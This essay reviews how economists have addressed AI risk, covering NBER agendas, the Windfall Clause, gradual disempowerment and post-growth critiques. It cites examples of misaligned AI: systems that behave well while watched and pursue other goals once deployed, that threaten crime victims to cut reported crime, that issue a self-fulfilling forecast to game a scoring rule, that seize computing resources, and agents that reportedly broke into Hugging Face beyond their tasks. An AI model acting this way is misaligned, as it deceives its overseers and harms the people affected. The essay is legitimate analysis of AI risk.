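In the model, the economy keeps working after every disaster. In a version that runs over many years, a common loss destroys 20% of income. People can then afford 20% less AI the next year, useful AI becomes scarcer, and agents divert less. The yearly chance of another loss falls from 4.88% to 2.97%, then climbs back as saving gradually rebuilds the stock of AI. These results require people to survive the loss and still decide how much AI to install. The model could not easily include a loss that nobody survives, because it measures welfare as the logarithm of consumption, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Even the smallest chance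 of losing everything would therefore outweigh any benefit from AI.

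## Whether economists moved the debate toward distribution and power

Economists who study advanced AI have written mostly about jobs, inequality and market power. Tables of contents give a fair picture of what they wrote about, but showing that they also drew the wider debate on AI risk away from misalignment would require evidence that people outside economics changed what they worked on.

### What economists put on their agendas

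The NBER has produced two large collections on AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) edited the first, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, after a conference in September 2017. The second, on transformative AI, followed a conference at Stanford in September 2025. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "Grand Challenges" for the profession. A November 2024 draft had 16 numbered questions.

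| Collection or agenda | Items | On jobs, income or power | On AI as an agent, AI safety or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First NBER volume (2019) | 24 chapters | 9 | 0 |
| Draft agenda (2024) | 16 questions | 5 | 2 |
| Published agenda (2025) | 9 challenges | 2 | 1 |
| NBER volume on transformative AI | 16 chapters | 6 | 3 |

The nine chapters in the first row are the whole section on growth, jobs and inequality in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. No title in the University of Chicago Press's contents list for the book is about an AI's own aims. The closest is "Punishing Robots", which is about liability law.

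Three chapters in the later volume might count as being about AI's own aims. Hadfield and Koh write about an economy of AI agents, Jones about spending to reduce existential risk, and Shahidi and colleagues about markets in which AI agents search and bargain for people. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a tension in Shahidi and colleagues' chapter between agents that platforms provide and agents that users control, which is a conflict between people. Jones doesn't specify what a dangerous AI would want. On a strict count, then, only Hadfield and Koh's chapter is about AI's own aims, one of the volume's sixteen.

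Relevant work can also be hard to identify from its title. Korinek and Stiglitz's chapter in the 2019 volume has "income distribution" in its title, but it also covers competition between people and machines for land and energy. Korinek and Lockwood's chapter on public finance in the later volume ends by discussing taxes on autonomous AI systems. Economists may put such ideas under distribution because they already use that heading.

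Even the questions about alignment are mostly about people. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) lists four from the 2025 agenda: how the costs of safety compare with its benefits, what incentives developers have to make AI safe, how to improve those incentives, and whether markets could help. An economist could answer all four while treating AI like a dangerous chemical. The 2024 draft goes a little further by including the question of how AI systems might learn and combine people's preferences. It also mentions economists' experience with the principal-agent problem.

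The description of what economists wrote about is correct, though the share of work on safety has risen from a very low start. The emphasis partly reflects the instructions given to participants in the 2025 conference. The organisers told them to assume millions of AI systems at least as capable as the best human minds and to work out what that would mean for their own fields, which would lead a labour economist to write about labour.

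A public statement from July 2026 shows how little an agenda can tell us about its organisers' beliefs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced *We Must Act Now*, whose backers included sixteen Nobel laureates and which warned that AI could transform the economy at unprecedented speed. Forbes (2026) reprinted its three points on the economy, in which the only risk named is large-scale job displacement. But Korinek, one of the four organisers, had already urged economists to work on alignment, so the three points evidently didn't cover everything he worried about.

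### An agenda with room for misalignment

At least one economics agenda covered both misalignment and distribution from the start. Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, divided the subject into governance, which includes sharing AI's benefits and spreading power, and controllability, which means getting AI systems to do reliably what people want. She wrote an introduction to controllability for economists and suggested five areas where they could contribute, including conflict between AI systems and the design of prediction markets.

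To illustrate a badly specified goal, she describes an AI system trained to reduce the number of reported crimes. A capable enough system might find it easier to threaten victims into silence than to prevent crime. She also warns that a system can behave well during training because it detects that people are watching, then pursue a different goal once deployed.

Economists have relevant tools for prediction. They often score forecasts with formulas that reward honesty, but Siegmann points out that the usual formulas fail if the forecast changes what happens. Suppose a bank's customers ask an AI system how likely the bank is to collapse. If the forecast is 50%, they stay calm and the chance is 50%, but if the forecast is 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 95%.

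Both forecasts are accurate. But if the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a collapse, 0 for survival), it averages 0.25 for the first and about 0.05 for the second. A system that optimized only its score would therefore issue the second forecast and start the bank run.

Siegmann is less impressed by the principal-agent analogy than Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are. She thinks it illustrates how hard it is to specify a goal, but hadn't helped anyone solve the alignment problem when she wrote. Designers can retrain an AI's preferences, which employers can't do to their staff. She finds AI training closer in some ways to a re-education camp, where prisoners may learn to pretend.

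Her agenda was a preliminary draft by one researcher, so it is weak evidence of what most economists thought. But it shows that an economist could take misalignment seriously while still addressing inequality. Siegmann's companion paper for newcomers also covers both, along with misuse and concentration of power.

### How economists could have changed the debate

Economists could have influenced the debate on AI risk through concepts, policy proposals, jobs or money. Of the concepts, structural risk probably did the most to widen the debate. It refers to harm that arises from incentives and institutions without an accident or a malicious actor. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought it into discussions of AI in 2019.

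Suppose two freight companies can each save 4 by skipping safety checks on their AI systems. A company that skips them causes an expected loss of 3 to itself and 3 to its rival. Each company gains 1 by skipping the checks whatever the other does, so both skip them. Each then saves 4 but has an expected loss of 6, which leaves it 2 worse off than if both had kept the checks, although neither broke a rule or wanted any harm.

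Economists call this an externality and have studied it for a century. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe are political scientists, and the concept of structural risk doesn't exclude misalignment. In the freight example, the unchecked systems could be dangerous because they have aims of their own. People can also discuss structural risk without mentioning such aims. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for concentration of power, automated persuasion and the erosion of democracy.

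In 2020 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that Dafoe founded, proposed the Windfall Clause, the best-known early plan for sharing AI's profits. Under the clause, AI companies would promise to give away a substantial part of any exceptionally large profits, which Siegmann describes as those a company could not have made without transformative AI. The money would ease unemployment and inequality and help keep society stable during the transition.

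The clause relies on the human ownership assumption. Suppose a company promises to donate half of any yearly profit above $500 billion. If it makes $900 billion, it donates $200 billion. If its AI systems divert a third of the $900 billion, its profit is $600 billion and it donates only $50 billion. Even a sensible proposal can therefore do little for people who have lost control of the AI.

Governance researchers were discussing these ideas several years before the NBER held its conference on transformative AI. Cullen O'Keefe, lead author on the Windfall Clause report, is a lawyer. This makes it hard to argue that economists brought distribution into the debate, although economists such as Korinek had been writing about it since at least 2018.

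Economists have also taken advisory and research roles close to AI developers. Korinek is affiliated with GovAI, and Restrepo advises Anthropic. In his NBER research summary, Korinek describes guidelines that he and Katya Klinova wrote to help developers judge how their products affect workers. Such work gives economists a way to put labour on a company's agenda, and could also let them bring up alignment.

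Some economists have also taken ideas from outside their field. In slides for an AI safety seminar, Growiec says he used to study long-run growth on the principle of "the more, the better" and has recently changed his research agenda to include AI takeover and human extinction. In his 2024 article on existential risk, he suggested more public funding for AI safety research. Jones took the idea of a misaligned superintelligence from people outside economics.

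Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek thank the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft for supporting the NBER initiative behind their volume. That initiative funds research on digital economics, so without this conference the money would probably have gone to other economists. Economics would displace alignment work if, for example, a foundation cut its alignment grants to pay for studies of wages, or a safety team dropped its work on deceptive systems to study unemployment. Even then, economists might bring enough new people and money into the field to make up for the loss.

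The editors' introduction does change the subject once. Jones's examples of existential risk include a superintelligence that escapes human control, but the editors say that three other chapters suggest ways AI could go catastrophically wrong. One is about a collapse in the supply of reliable information, another about centralised decision making and the third about concentrated markets. A reader who saw only this passage could conclude that existential risk from AI is mainly a problem of institutions. But editors have to connect the chapters they have, and one passage in an introduction is far from showing that the wider debate moved.

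### The case for worrying about people first

If economists did move some attention towards power, they may have been right to. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) makes an early version of this case. It argues that leading AI companies are wrong to try to build autonomous systems that outperform people, because doing so is wasteful and dangerous. Building such systems takes few engineers, so a handful of people end up directing an enormous amount of capital.

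The paper's example is Microsoft's $1 billion investment, through OpenAI, in developing the language model GPT-3. About 150 people worked on the model, so the investment was nearly $7 million per person. By the paper's estimate, Soviet investment in 1975 was roughly the same amount per employee of the state planning agency.

Siddarth and colleagues had better evidence of harm to workers than anyone then had of harm from misaligned AI. Using estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo, they report that from 1947 to 1987 new tasks for American workers roughly made up for the tasks machines took over. After 1987, automation sped up, new tasks appeared more slowly and labour's share of income fell. These figures describe earlier technology, so they are only indirect evidence about advanced AI.

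The paper lists machine autonomy as one of three commitments that define the companies' vision, along with competing with humans and centralisation. It proposes redirecting research towards tools that help people cooperate, with Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy as models. A tool that can't act by itself can't divert resources, so this proposal would reduce the danger of misalignment, though the paper recommends it for other reasons. The proposal would work only if developers adopted it, and the largest companies have since invested heavily in autonomous agents.

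Acemoglu went further in 2024, when he argued that the AI safety debate's focus on machines' objectives is misplaced because it distracts from the people who control the machines and how they will use them.

The argument is strongest when alignment succeeds. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, some of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI systems that reliably obeyed him would remove this obstacle. Better technical alignment could therefore make concentration of power worse, and people who considered only alignment would miss this risk.

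But the argument assumes that somebody controls the machines. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went beyond their assigned tasks, and a fairer distribution of OpenAI's shares would not have stopped them. Acemoglu could answer that people decided to build the agents and to test them with inadequate safeguards. That is true, so rules for companies are part of the solution. But regulators would need to know how such systems behave without supervision in order to write those rules.

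Acemoglu has taken extreme risks seriously in his research. He and Lensman built a model in which it is best to delay a technology that might cause irreversible damage, and the model applies whether a dictator or a machine causes the damage. He disagrees with AI safety researchers mostly about where the damage would come from, so treating AI as an input doesn't seem to have hidden the possibility of disaster from him.

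### When people are no longer needed

Concern about power has also grown among people who work on AI safety. In December 2024 Rudolf Laine, who came to the subject from AI research, argued that capital will matter more than ever once AI can replace human labour. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Money is currently a poor substitute for talent. Rich people find it hard to recognise the best workers, and the best workers often care about something other than pay.
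2. AI removes this difficulty, because anyone with enough computers can run copies of the best AI worker.
3. People without capital lose their main source of influence, since nobody needs them to work.
4. Governments then have less reason to look after them.

Laine illustrates the first step with the Wright brothers, who built an aeroplane on the earnings of a bicycle shop and beat the well-funded Samuel Langley. He also says the rocket company Blue Origin fell behind SpaceX despite having much better funding for most of its history, but one reader disputed this, replying that SpaceX never had less money.

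The fourth step matters most. Laine thinks modern states treat people well partly because those states benefit from educated workers and prosperous customers. Feudal lords gained more by taking whatever they could from illiterate peasants. A state that runs on AI would need neither to exploit its people nor to invest in them. People could still receive a generous basic income, but they would depend on the goodwill of whoever paid it.

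Restrepo's model shows how quickly this leverage could disappear. In the earlier example with 100 workers, a general strike cuts output by half if the economy has 200 units of compute, but by only 1% if it has 19,800. Wages are no lower in the second case. With a flat tax on all income, the government would lose the same percentage of its revenue as the economy loses in output.

The machines in this calculation are ordinary inputs with no aims, so a standard production model can represent an important way for people to lose influence. Economists who use such a model have no technical reason to miss it. The model doesn't predict how a government will respond. Today's governments support pensioners and disabled people who produce little for the market, partly because they can vote and partly because other people care about them. Laine regards democracy as the best protection available, but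 notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

Jan Kulveit and several colleagues developed a broader version of this concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems depend on human participation. As AI replaces people in one institution after another, each has less reason to respond to what people want. The effects can reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and voters who depend on the state for their income may be poorly placed to resist.

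This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. It is a form of the passive loss of control that Uuk and colleagues describe, and misaligned systems would make it worse. One reader of Laine's essay suggested that rich people who rely on much more intelligent advisers might have power only on paper, while the advisers made the decisions. In that case capital would matter more than ever, but its owners might not control how it was used.

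Kulveit's role counts against the simple story that economists shifted the debate from misalignment to power. He is one of the sharpest critics of economists for ignoring AI's aims, and he also helped write a leading account of how people could lose power without a hostile AI. He came to worry about power by thinking about what alignment would leave unsolved.

Laine's experience suggests that attention can shift toward distribution without economists' influence. He later complained that readers had mostly discussed whether to save money before AGI arrives and how bad inequality between people would be, when he had wanted to discuss humanity's collective position and whether societies would still be able to change. His readers were largely people interested in AI risk, and they seem to have found inequality easier to discuss, perhaps because it is more familiar.

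### An economy with the wrong objective

O'Neill and colleagues argue that alignment is also an economic problem, because companies are trying to align AI with human values inside an economy that pursues growth at the expense of human well-being and the environment. They work in post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries. In their view, an AI trained to pursue endless growth could come to treat people as just another resource.

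One of their remedies is satisficing, which means reaching an adequate level of several important things without maximising any of them. It would have helped in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, where a recommendation system pushed revenue and engagement too far. If the system had stopped once both reached 5, it would have stayed at the best point for its designer. With a target of 7, diversity and well-being would have fallen to 1. So satisficing works well in this example if someone chooses the right targets.

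It is less reliable for a very capable system that tries to make certain it has met its target. Siegmann imagines an AI that has to estimate a number as confidently as possible and takes over the world's computers to keep checking its answer. A system that had to guarantee everyone enough food might likewise keep acquiring resources to make a shortage slightly less likely.

O'Neill and colleagues also recommend limits on energy and computing, non-profit or collective ownership of AI companies, and a preference for tools over autonomous agents. Limits on computing could slow a dangerous race regardless of one's views on growth. The case for non-profit ownership is weaker. As Siegmann noted in 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board had the final say over the company at the time, and OpenAI was already one of the main competitors in the race. Governments competing for military advantage could also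 cut corners on safety without a profit motive.

The main weakness in their argument is that it doesn't separate an economy's goals from a machine's. An AI system can become misaligned without being told to maximise GDP. A hospital run by a cooperative could train an AI system to shorten waiting lists, and the system might learn to remove patients from the list without treating them. A better economic system might give the hospital more time to notice the problem and less reason to hide it, but someone would still have to find out what the AI had learned to do.
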